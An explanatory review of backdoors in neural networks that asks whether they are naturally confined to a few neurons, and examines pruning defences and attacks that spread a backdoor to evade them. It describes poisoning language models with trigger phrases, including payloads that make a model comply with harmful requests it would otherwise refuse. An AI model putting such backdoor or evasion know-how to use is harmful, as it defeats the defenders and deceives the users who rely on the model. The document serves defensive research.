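# Are neural network backdoors localized by nature, or only because of how they are usually made?

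## What a backdoor is and which parts of a network might hold it

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. When a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, the network produces behaviour that an attacker chose, called the payload. On other inputs, it behaves much as a network without the backdoor would. A trigger can be a few bright pixels, a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a topic of conversation. A payload can be a wrong label, gibberish, or an answer that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give.

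Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test sets contain no triggers. Someone who distrusts a network has to guess the trigger or look inside the network, and a buyer can often do only the latter. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme also found weaknesses that nobody planted, which it calls natural trojans, such as a network associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider can exploit these too, but strictly speaking, a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker planted.

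### The patch example

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*, starting with small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They picked training images at random and made copies with a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They gave the copies a wrong label, added them to the training data and retrained the network. Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions match the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Unless the network memorises the altered images one by one, it matches their labels by connecting the bright corner with the digit the attacker chose.

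In one version of the experiment, Gu and colleagues labeled doctored images of one digit as another, testing all 90 such pairs. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

Later studies mostly use a harder dataset, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify any image with a certain patch as "bird". They take 5% of the training images (2,500 pictures of trucks, frogs, ships and so on), paste the same 3×3-pixel patch onto each, and change the labels to "bird". The network then trains on the altered and unaltered images together in the usual way. Afterwards it classifies a photograph of a truck as a truck, but classifies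 the same photograph with the patch as a bird.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran a patch attack of this size on ResNet18, a common image classifier, and got two numbers that anyone who studies backdoors will want:

- Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without the trigger. Here it was 93.13%.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Here it was 100%.

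Neither figure means much alone. A network that labels every picture "bird" has a perfect attack success rate but a clean accuracy of 10%. A clean accuracy of 93.13% would be unlikely to make a buyer suspicious. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% for a closely related network trained without a backdoor. The set-ups differ, so the half-point gap does not measure how much the backdoor lowered accuracy.

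Wu and colleagues also track robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label. This matters for evaluating repairs, because a repair can break the link between the patch and "bird" and still leave the network calling the patched truck a frog.

A trigger can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign detector with a yellow square as the trigger, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector labelled the stop sign in the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

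### What the attacker controls

In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls only some of the training data. Somebody else designs and trains the network, and may never notice the poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). A hundred of these documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

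The same team planted other payloads in language models, including switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused. They also tried phrases that resembled the trigger, and the backdoored models mostly ignored them. A defender who guesses almost the right phrase may therefore still see no sign of the backdoor.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker supplies the finished model and can add training data, change the training settings or set weights by hand before handing it over. Gu and colleagues considered this kind of attacker, such as a cloud service that trains a network to a customer's specification or a stranger who uploads one to a public repository for others to adapt. The customer checks only that the network has the agreed design and scores well on a private test set.

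Adapting a downloaded network does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, and the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 61.6% of signs with the trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI agents between an attacker who supplies poisoned training data and one who supplies an already backdoored base model. It adds a third attacker, who has no direct access to the data but plants material in the environment where the developer collects it.

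These categories describe an attacker's powers, and a powerful attacker may still use a simple method. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set every weight by hand, but they mostly inserted their backdoors by poisoning training data. The extra power matters when the attacker cares where in the network the backdoor sits. A data poisoner can choose the examples, but someone else controls the training run that determines which neurons respond to the patch. A supply-chain attacker can interfere with that run, inspect the result, and train again if the backdoor is too conspicuous.

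### Neurons, channels and heads

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron computes a single number in the new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function. For a whole layer,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list from the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases that training sets, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The neuron's output is its activation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero, and several defences against backdoors start from that distinction.

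Image classifiers such as ResNet18 are convolutional networks, in which neurons share weights. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and its outputs at all positions form a channel. The first layer of Gu and colleagues' digit network has 16 filters of five by five pixels. Each filter turns the 28 by 28 image into a 24 by 24 grid, so a single channel contains 576 neurons that all use the same 25 weights. A filter whose weights matched the attacker's pattern would give a large output in the corner when the pattern was there and small outputs elsewhere. Because the neurons in a channel share a filter, researchers usually remove the whole channel. Many of them, including Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, call the channel a "neuron".

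Language models are mostly transformers, which have a different layout. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons. An attention head computes, for each token, a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. The neurons then work on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list; each adds its output to it. In the usual design, if $x$ is a token's list on entry to a layer, then

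$$x' = x + \sum_h A_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + M(x'),$$

where $A_h$ is the output of head $h$ at that token and $M$ is the block of neurons. This running sum, to which every layer adds, is the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the sum as it stands after the last layer.

In a text backdoor, the trigger phrase sits at one place in the prompt and the payload appears later, perhaps many tokens later. Attention heads are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information from one token to another, so at least some heads must take part, though the architecture doesn't determine how many.

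Neurons, channels and attention heads are all units, meaning parts of a network that can be removed separately. Ablating a unit means switching it off for a test, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over ordinary inputs, and measuring what changes. Pruning a unit means switching it off permanently to repair the network. In the example of the patched pictures, a defender who knew the trigger could ablate a few channels and rerun the test images with and without the patch. If the attack success rate fell sharply and clean accuracy stayed near 93%, those channels would be good candidates for pruning.

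### Directions in activation space

Units are not the only things one can look for. The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a list of $n$ numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the activations, treated as one quantity:

$$s = d_1 a_1 + d_2 a_2 + \dots + d_n a_n.$$

A direction can have nonzero weights on every neuron in the layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

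A backdoor can be faint in every individual neuron and still be obvious to someone who knows which direction to measure. Suppose the activations of 400 neurons vary independently from input to input with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises each of them by 0.25. In any one neuron, the change is hard to tell from normal variation. But along the direction that gives each neuron a weight of 0.05, normal variation still has a standard deviation of 1, while the trigger produces a shift of 400 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 5. A later neuron can easily respond to that shift, because neurons compute weighted sums.

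One can also ablate a direction. If the weights $d$ have length 1, as the 400 weights of 0.05 do, subtracting $s$ times $d$ from the activations removes the component along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. In a transformer, the natural place to do this is the residual stream, where many heads and neurons in different layers may each add a little along the same direction.

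### Whether a backdoor has to sit in a few units

Gu and colleagues first considered a backdoor built as a second network alongside the original. The second network is trained only to detect the trigger, and a final layer overrides the original network's answer whenever the detector fires. An inspector could easily find the second network and delete it. But the user normally specifies the design, so the attacker cannot add parts, and the detector has to share a fixed set of neurons with the network's normal task. The definition of a backdoor does not require it to occupy a separate part of the network.

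If every backdoor were in a few units, a defender could plausibly remove it by finding units that behave unusually, pruning them, and checking that the network is still accurate on clean inputs. But an attacker who knows about this defense could avoid it if only the usual attacks leave backdoors in a few units. Early evidence supports both possibilities. Liu and colleagues disabled several backdoors by pruning neurons that had low activation on clean inputs, and in the same paper built an attack that put the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. Xu and colleagues found conspicuous neurons across common attacks, then designed an attack called Grond to spread the backdoor through the network.

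So an attacker can design a backdoor to escape at least some searches for a few suspicious units. A defender who faces an unknown attacker also needs to know why so many backdoors are easy to find when nobody has tried to hide them, which is much less clear. Ordinary training may tend to produce compact solutions whatever the trigger, or researchers may have repeatedly used triggers that a few neurons can detect, such as a bright patch in a fixed corner.

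## What it means for a backdoor to be localized

Researchers often take it for granted that backdoors sit in a few units. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), for instance, mentions "the fact that backdoor functionality is concentrated in a few neurons" as something many repairs exploit. But "concentrated" can stand for at least four claims:

- Selectivity: few units respond to the trigger.
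- Necessity: removing a few units ends the backdoor.
- Sufficiency: activating a few units produces the payload without the trigger.
- Separability: removing the units that carry the backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact.

To repair a network by pruning, a defender needs necessity and separability to hold for the same units, so it makes sense to keep the word "localized" for that combination. If $f$ is the network and $f_{-S}$ is the same network with a set of units $S$ switched off, the backdoor is localized when some small $S$ gives

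$$\text{ASR}(f_{-S}) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{CA}(f_{-S}) \approx \text{CA}(f),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and CA is clean accuracy. This only requires that such a set exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Selectivity and sufficiency can guide the search, but a unit can have either property and still be the wrong one to prune.

### Testing the four claims

Anyone who knows the trigger can measure selectivity by running the network on the same inputs with and without it and recording how much each unit's output changes. The average is the trigger-activated change, and Xu and colleagues treat neurons with high values as contributing more to the backdoor. The measurement doesn't establish this, because a neuron can respond to a bright patch without affecting any later layer. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) similarly found features in a language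 model that identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing them had no effect on the payload.

Testing whether neurons are necessary for a backdoor requires ablating them, and the result can depend on the layer. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, pruned a small digit classifier with a backdoor. Removing two neurons from the second layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer still left attack success at 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.48%. Someone who tested only this later layer would have concluded that the backdoor was diffuse. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the trigger's signal passes through a couple of channels and then spreads to the many neurons that take input from them.

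There is also no agreed limit on how many units count as "few". ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons if each channel counts as one neuron, as Wu and Wang count them. Against a trigger blended over the whole image, their method pruned 233 neurons, just under 5%, and reduced attack success to 0.46%. A weaker setting pruned 159 and left attack success at 65.19%. Neither set was necessarily the smallest with the same effect.

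A failed repair is weak evidence that a backdoor is not localized. Xu and colleagues tried four pruning methods on the patch backdoor described earlier, which left attack success rates of 71.71%, 49.02%, 13.82% and 1.06%. Someone who tried only the least effective method could have concluded that the backdoor had no small removable core. The most effective method, Wu and Wang's, lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

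To test sufficiency instead, the tester leaves out the trigger and turns units on. The *ABS* scanner (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this one neuron at a time. For each clean image, it varies one neuron's activation, holds the other neurons in the layer at their values for that image, and records the score of every label. It flags the neuron if the same label rises well above the others on every image. It then searches for a small input pattern that increases the flagged neuron's activation while changing the other neurons as little as possible. If pasting that pattern onto other clean images gives them all the same label, the scanner reports a backdoor.

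In backdoored networks, Liu, Lee and colleagues found between two and eight such neurons on average, depending on the design and the dataset. A pattern built from any one of them was enough to make the network misclassify other images. But the scanner also found sufficient neurons in clean networks, where nobody had planted a backdoor. In some clean CIFAR-10 networks, it built patterns that looked like deer antlers and made the network classify other pictures as deer. The most successful patterns in clean networks worked on 80% of the test images. A sufficient neuron can therefore represent a strong ordinary feature as easily as a backdoor.

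Activating many units at once can also produce the payload, so producing it does not show whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few units. Wu and Wang slightly changed the weights and biases of all the neurons in a network at once, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's label, even though the images did not contain the trigger.

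Parts of a model can also be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Antoun and colleagues worked with language models in which one three-word trigger makes an English prompt continue in French and another makes it continue in German. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They tested these directions as one would test units, removing selected ones from triggered prompts to test necessity and adding them to ordinary prompts to test sufficiency. They counted a removal only if the model still switched language at least half the time when the autoencoder rewrote its activations with no directions removed, since a poor rewriting could break the backdoor by itself.

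In one run on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the selected directions cut German continuations from 92% to zero. But in a layer-by-layer test of the model, adding such directions never produced German on more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for one direction to make it switch to German. In the eighth layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, adding a direction produced French on 98% of ordinary prompts, while removals reduced triggered French by at most 5 points. When the team used an autoencoder trained on text with more examples of the trigger, removals in the same layer worked well and additions hardly worked at all. These tests apply only to the chosen directions, so one result can't establish that a whole layer is necessary or sufficient.

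Separability rules out some trivial answers. In the CIFAR-10 example, switching off the network's output for "bird" would end the backdoor, and forcing that output high would produce the payload on any image. That one unit is both necessary and sufficient, but without it the network can't recognise any of the 1,000 birds in the test set. Adap-blend, an attack that makes triggered images resemble ordinary ones in the network's internal features, provides a less obvious case. One of the pruning methods that Xu and colleagues tested reduced the attack's success rate from 99.67% to 1.56%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 78.63%. What the method pruned was necessary for the backdoor, but few users would accept that loss of accuracy.

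### Spread, redundant and entangled backdoors

A pruning attempt can fail for several reasons. Suppose, for example, that a payload appears whenever the signals from certain units add up to at least 5, and that the trigger switches on all of these units.

| Units that carry the signal | Total signal | Removals needed to stop the payload | Signal from one unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit carrying 12 | 12 | 1 | 12 (payload appears) |
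| Twelve units carrying 1 each | 12 | 8 | 1 (no payload) |
| Three units carrying 12 each | 36 | 3 | 12 (payload appears) |

If one unit carries 12, removing it stops the payload. If twelve units carry 1 each, the payload survives seven removals, because the remaining five units still supply 5, but the eighth removal leaves 4 and stops it. This backdoor is spread, meaning that many units each carry a small share of the effect. If three units carry 12 each, the payload survives until all three are removed. This backdoor is redundant, because any one of its units is enough to produce the payload.

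A defender who ablates one unit at a time, restoring each before trying the next, would miss both the spread backdoor and the redundant one. Attack success would stay at 100%, so every unit would look irrelevant. To tell the two apart, the defender could leave out the trigger and set one of the backdoor's units to the value the trigger normally gives it. This produces the payload only if the backdoor is redundant. In a real network, the signal's strength varies between inputs, so attack success would fall gradually as more units are removed, rather than suddenly at the eighth.

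A redundant backdoor can still be localized, since three units out of thousands is a small set, but those units are hard to find. ResNet-18's 4,810 channels contain about 18.5 billion possible sets of three, far too many to test one by one, so the defender needs some clue to identify all three. A spread backdoor is harder to remove the more units it uses. If 1,200 units carried 0.01 each, the total would still be 12, but the defender would have to remove 701 of them.

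The example also shows why the ABS result is hard to interpret. The scanner can push a neuron well beyond the value that the real trigger gives it, so finding several neurons that can each redirect an image does not establish that the backdoor is redundant. In the example, the trigger raises each of the twelve weak units only to 1, but raising one of them to 5 produces the payload. To establish redundancy, a tester would have to keep each neuron within the range it reaches under the real trigger, or remove all but one of the suspected neurons and check that the trigger still works.

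An entangled backdoor sits in units that clean behaviour also depends on. Suppose the single unit carrying 12 also helps the network distinguish birds from aeroplanes, and that removing it lowers clean accuracy by six points. A defender who will accept a loss of at most four points will never remove it. Entanglement does not depend on the number of units, so a spread or redundant backdoor can also be entangled.

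A unit can even be necessary to a backdoor without responding to the trigger. Suppose one unit always supplies 3, and the trigger makes other units add another 3. The total of 6 produces the payload. Removing the constant unit leaves only 3, so the backdoor fails. A search for units that react to the trigger would miss this unit, because the trigger doesn't change its output.

These distinctions are easy to miss when interpreting an experiment. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, and an attack that leaves the poisoned examples correctly labeled. The experiment pruned one late layer, starting with the neurons that fired least on clean data and stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success didn't change in three of the cases and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to entanglement,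 meaning that the trigger ends up in neurons the network also uses for clean inputs. That is plausible, but a spread or redundant backdoor could also survive this pruning. Stronger evidence for entanglement would identify units whose removal eliminates the backdoor, then show that removing any such set of units also lowers clean accuracy.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

The claim that backdoors are localized by nature can also be stronger or weaker. The strongest version is that every possible backdoor is localized. A single working backdoor with no small removable set would refute this version, however unusual the method that produced the backdoor.

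Such a backdoor is easy to construct on paper. We can replace a neuron that carries the trigger's signal with 1,200 copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide each copy's outgoing weights by 1,200. We then do the same in any other layer where a few neurons carry the signal. The network still gives exactly the same answers on every input, but removing a handful of copies makes almost no difference. So a backdoor's behaviour alone doesn't determine whether it is localized. The method needs spare neurons, and an inspector would quickly notice the identical copies, but the strong claim covers every backdoor, including those that are easy to detect.

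Grond, the attack that Xu and colleagues designed to spread a backdoor, is a more practical counterexample. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it still succeeded on at least 85% of triggered images after each of four pruning methods, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. A better search might still find a small set, but anyone defending the strong claim now has to produce it.

A more moderate claim is that ordinary training localizes backdoors unless someone prevents it. Neither the copied neurons nor Grond counts against this, because in both cases somebody deliberately interfered. To refute it, researchers would need to show that serious searches regularly fail to find a small removable set for backdoors made by plain poisoning, across a range of triggers and payloads. One or two exceptions would only limit the claim, since it describes a tendency.

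Narcissus, a poisoning attack that leaves the labels correct, is one candidate for such an exception. It was not designed to spread its effect over many neurons, yet it still succeeded more than 94% of the time after three of the four pruning methods that Xu and colleagues used. The fourth reduced its success rate only to 49.18%.

The evidence from language models is less clear. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, pruned models with two kinds of backdoor: a refusal backdoor, which stops the model refusing harmful requests, and a sentiment backdoor, which makes its answers strongly negative. They conclude that the refusal backdoor is more compact than general ability and that the sentiment backdoor is at least as distributed as general ability. But pruning half of the attention heads or half of the neuron blocks didn't separate the two kinds very sharply. Attack success fell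 from about 21% to 10% or 7% for the refusal backdoors, and from 46% to about 26% for the sentiment backdoors. In both cases, the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

The contrast grew when Hughes and colleagues pruned 90% of the model. The sentiment backdoors' success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the exam score fell to chance. But a badly damaged model might sound negative with or without the trigger, so the rise alone doesn't show that the backdoor survived. The team also didn't target units connected with the backdoor. The experiment compares how well different behaviours withstand general damage, which is only indirect evidence about whether a small, removable set of units exists.

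The weakest claim is that the attacks researchers usually study happen to be localized. Testing it means looking for small removable sets in networks backdoored by those attacks. The comparison by Xu and colleagues supports the claim fairly well. For ten of the twelve existing attacks, at least one pruning method brought attack success below 7% while reducing clean accuracy by less than five points. Narcissus and Adap-blend were the exceptions. The comparison would have been evidence against the claim if most of the twelve had behaved like those two.

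Even a perfect score would not prove the claim about ordinary training, because the usual attacks are a narrow sample. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, introduced an attack that edits weights directly, and it says that attackers had until then inserted backdoors only by poisoning. Many of the standard poisoning experiments use image classifiers, a fixed trigger and a single target label. To find out whether training or the choice of trigger makes those backdoors compact, researchers have to vary the trigger and the payload while keeping the training procedure the same.

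## Evidence that ordinary poisoning concentrates a trigger in few neurons

Most of the evidence that backdoors are concentrated in few neurons comes from attempts to remove them. Researchers poison the training data of an image classifier, delete some of its neurons, and check whether this removes the backdoor and preserves accuracy on clean images.

### Removing neurons that clean inputs leave idle

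Gu and colleagues observed that triggered images activate neurons that stay dormant on clean images. If backdoors use a network's spare capacity, a defender should be able to disable them by removing dormant neurons, without knowing the trigger. In 2018, Liu and colleagues followed up by testing this on three networks with backdoors copied from earlier studies.

| Network's task | Trigger | Payload | Clean accuracy | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
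|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | A pair of sunglasses | One chosen person's name | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A noise pattern | The next digit up | 99% | 77% | 13% |
| Recognising traffic signs | A Post-it note | Any wrong type of sign | 85% | 99% | 35% |

They ran each network on clean inputs, recorded the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer, and removed the channels one at a time, starting with the least active. In all three networks, attack success dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of the channels had been removed, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A real defender has no triggered inputs and can't see this drop, so they also tried a rule that a defender could follow, stopping once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The last column of the table gives attack success at that point. The traffic-sign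 result looks worse partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

These percentages do not measure the size of the backdoor. The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 channels, and 68% of them is 174, but the backdoor did not necessarily occupy that many. Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first removes channels that are idle on both clean and triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The second removes channels that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and attack success falls. The third removes channels that clean inputs use, and accuracy falls too. Only the channels removed in the second phase are evidence about the backdoor. If the layer had twice as many idle channels, the percentage would be higher even with an identical backdoor.

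The sharp drop doesn't show how large the middle group is either. A few strong channels could produce it, but so could many weak ones whose combined signal falls below the level required to trigger the payload. The experiment does support separability, because the defender could disable or weaken the backdoors by removing channels that the normal task hardly used.

Inactivity on clean inputs was also an unreliable guide to which neurons to prune. Xu and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning, which follows this pruning with some retraining on clean data, against twelve attacks on ResNet18, and six of the backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time. For four of those six, another pruning method cut attack success below 7% while lowering clean accuracy by less than five points. So these four backdoors did depend on neurons that could be removed, but Fine-Pruning removed the wrong ones.

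### Removing neurons that are easy to disturb

Wu and Wang looked for a different warning sign. A neuron that serves a backdoor may be silent on clean images and still be only a small change away from firing. As described earlier, slightly changing all the neurons of a backdoored network can make it give the attacker's label without the trigger. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, uses this sensitivity to choose which neurons to remove:

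1. Multiply the weights of each neuron by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, where $\delta$ and $\xi$ can be different for every neuron but must stay between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. Choose these changes so that the network makes more errors on a small batch of clean images.
3. Give each neuron a mask $m$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1. Adjust them slightly to reduce
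$$\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big),$$
where $L$ is the error on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ means that each neuron's parameters get that neuron's own multiplier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times, with new images and new changes each time.
5. Remove every neuron whose mask has ended up below 0.2, and restore the others to full strength.

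The first term in the formula keeps the network accurate, and the second makes it hard to disturb. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second term gets most of the weight. A neuron's mask shrinks when removing the neuron makes the network more stable and reduces accuracy only a little. Batch normalization rescales each channel's output and would cancel some of the changes, so in networks that use it, Wu and Wang alter the rescaling parameters instead.

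The method never retrains the remaining neurons, so any fall in attack success must come from removing the others. This makes its results better evidence about localization than those of a repair that combines pruning with retraining.

Wu and Wang tested the repair on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. Of the six attacks they tried, four only poisoned the training data, and the other two also trained a generator that made a different trigger for each image. Attack success started between 93% and 100%, then fell below 1% for five of the attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 points on average. With only 50 clean images, attack success still fell below 6% every time, but clean accuracy dropped by four to eight points.

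Wu and Wang tested whether the method was only detecting a side effect of poisoning. Relabelling 5% of the images as the target class leaves that class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750, and this imbalance could by itself make a network easy to push towards the target label. They trained a clean network with the same imbalance, using extra genuine images of the target class. When disturbed in the same way, it made about as many errors as an ordinary clean network and fewer than the backdoored networks.

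### How many neurons have to go

In their ablation study, Wu and Wang removed neurons in order of their mask values and tracked attack success and clean accuracy. The patch backdoor stopped working after they removed about 5% of the neurons, or roughly 240 of the 4,810 in ResNet-18.

Wu and Wang also trained a set of masks for clean accuracy alone, without disturbing the neurons. Removing about 5% of the neurons with these masks stopped the backdoor too, but clean accuracy began to fall noticeably as more were removed. They concluded that these masks did not separate the backdoor's neurons from those the normal task needed. Removing any one of many different sets of neurons may therefore be enough to stop a backdoor, but it is harder to find a set that the normal task doesn't need.

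The 5% figure probably overstates the number of neurons that matter. Wu and Wang found that when they ran the method for longer, they had to remove about one percentage point more of the neurons to get the same effect. They suspect that some neurons are easy to disturb for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. In their small convolutional digit classifier, the method removed eight of the 560 neurons when it could choose from every layer, but removing two from the second layer was nearly as effective. Removing more neurons doesn't always help. Removing 233 was enough against the blended trigger, but another setting removed 296 and left attack success at 31.34%.

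The count was very different for a network without convolutions. Wu and Wang used the same poisoned digits to train a five-layer fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The method removed 560 of its 2,000 neurons, or 28%, which is hard to call a small set. Removing them reduced attack success to 1.93% and clean accuracy from 98.08% to 93.86%.

With the same trigger and training data, the method removed eight units from the convolutional network and 560 from the fully connected one, so any claim about how few neurons a backdoor uses has to specify the architecture. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a "neuron" in the convolutional network is a whole channel, and the method may have removed far more than necessary from the fully connected network.

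The share varies even among convolutional networks. Wu and Wang also repaired patch backdoors in ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, a network designed to be small. Removing more than 5% of MobileNet-V2's neurons greatly reduced its clean accuracy, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

### Measuring the response to the trigger

A researcher who has the trigger doesn't need to guess which neurons are suspicious. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel $k$ in layer $l$ is

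$$\text{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\lVert f_l^{(k)}(x) - f_l^{(k)}(x') \right\rVert_2,$$

where $D$ is a set of clean images, $x'$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_l^{(k)}$ is the channel's output. This output is a grid of numbers. The double bars mean that we square the change at each position, add up the squares and take the square root. If the trigger changes four positions by 3 each and leaves the others alone, the result for that image is $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$. The average over all the images is the TAC. It treats increases and decreases alike, so a channel that the trigger suppresses also scores highly.

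Xu and colleagues calculated TAC for 512 neurons in backdoored and clean versions of ResNet18. The values were much higher in the backdoored networks, where some neurons stood out from the rest. This shows only that those neurons respond to the trigger, so the team also tested removing them. For each of ten common attacks, they zeroed the weights of every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, using a range of thresholds. For every attack, at least one threshold resulted in low attack success and high clean accuracy.

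This is close to a direct test of whether a backdoor is localized. It avoids the main weakness of blind pruning methods, which can fail because they pick the wrong neurons. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, but that doesn't matter because they were testing whether a suitable set of neurons existed. The test can also give evidence against localization. On Grond, an attack the team designed to spread a backdoor, removing high-TAC neurons reduced clean accuracy.

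However, a threshold on TAC limits how strongly the remaining neurons respond, not how many are removed. The test is therefore more direct evidence that the removed neurons were necessary and separable than that they were few. To show that the set was small, Xu and colleagues rely on the plots, in which a few neurons rise above the others.

TAC is useful for analysis but not for defence, because calculating it requires the trigger, and a defender who had the trigger would already know that the network was backdoored.

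Xu and colleagues also looked at FT-SAM, a repair that can change every neuron. It retrains a network on clean data in a way that reduces unusually large weights. On the patch backdoor, it cut attack success to 2.84% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point, and a few of the 512 neurons changed much more than the others. This is some evidence that pruning studies don't find compact backdoors only because they use pruning. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because FT-SAM focuses on neurons with large weights.

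### Finding the neurons without the trigger

If a poisoned network has a few unusual neurons, they may leave traces that a defender can measure. One method, channel Lipschitz pruning, needs only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le K\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how much the function can magnify a difference. A 3×3 patch changes only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but it has to change the network's answer, so a channel that helps the backdoor is likely to magnify small differences strongly. The method calculates an upper bound on this magnification for each channel and removes the channels with high bounds.

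In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this pruning reduced attack success below 10% for nine of the twelve attacks on ResNet18, and clean accuracy fell by less than five points each time. It did much worse on a larger task, which used InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, trained on images from 200 classes. Six of the eight existing attacks tested there still succeeded more than 60% of the time after pruning. The backdoors may have been less compact in that network, or the bound may have been worse at locating them. We can't tell which without a search that uses the trigger.

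Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked for traces in the values that neurons produce before the non-linear function. Across many images, these values usually form a single bell-shaped curve. In an ordinary neuron of a backdoored network, adding the trigger hardly moves the curve. But in a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered images form separate curves, so a mixture of the two can have two peaks. If a share $\rho$ of the images contains the trigger, Zheng and colleagues model the distribution as

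$$(1-\rho)\, N(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\, N(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2),$$

where $N$ is a normal distribution, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance on clean images, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are those on triggered ones.

A defender who has the poisoned training set, but doesn't know which images are poisoned, can look for this mixture. The team rescales each neuron's values to the same variance and measures their differential entropy, $-\int p(z) \log p(z)\, dz$. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a neuron with unusually low entropy is suspect.

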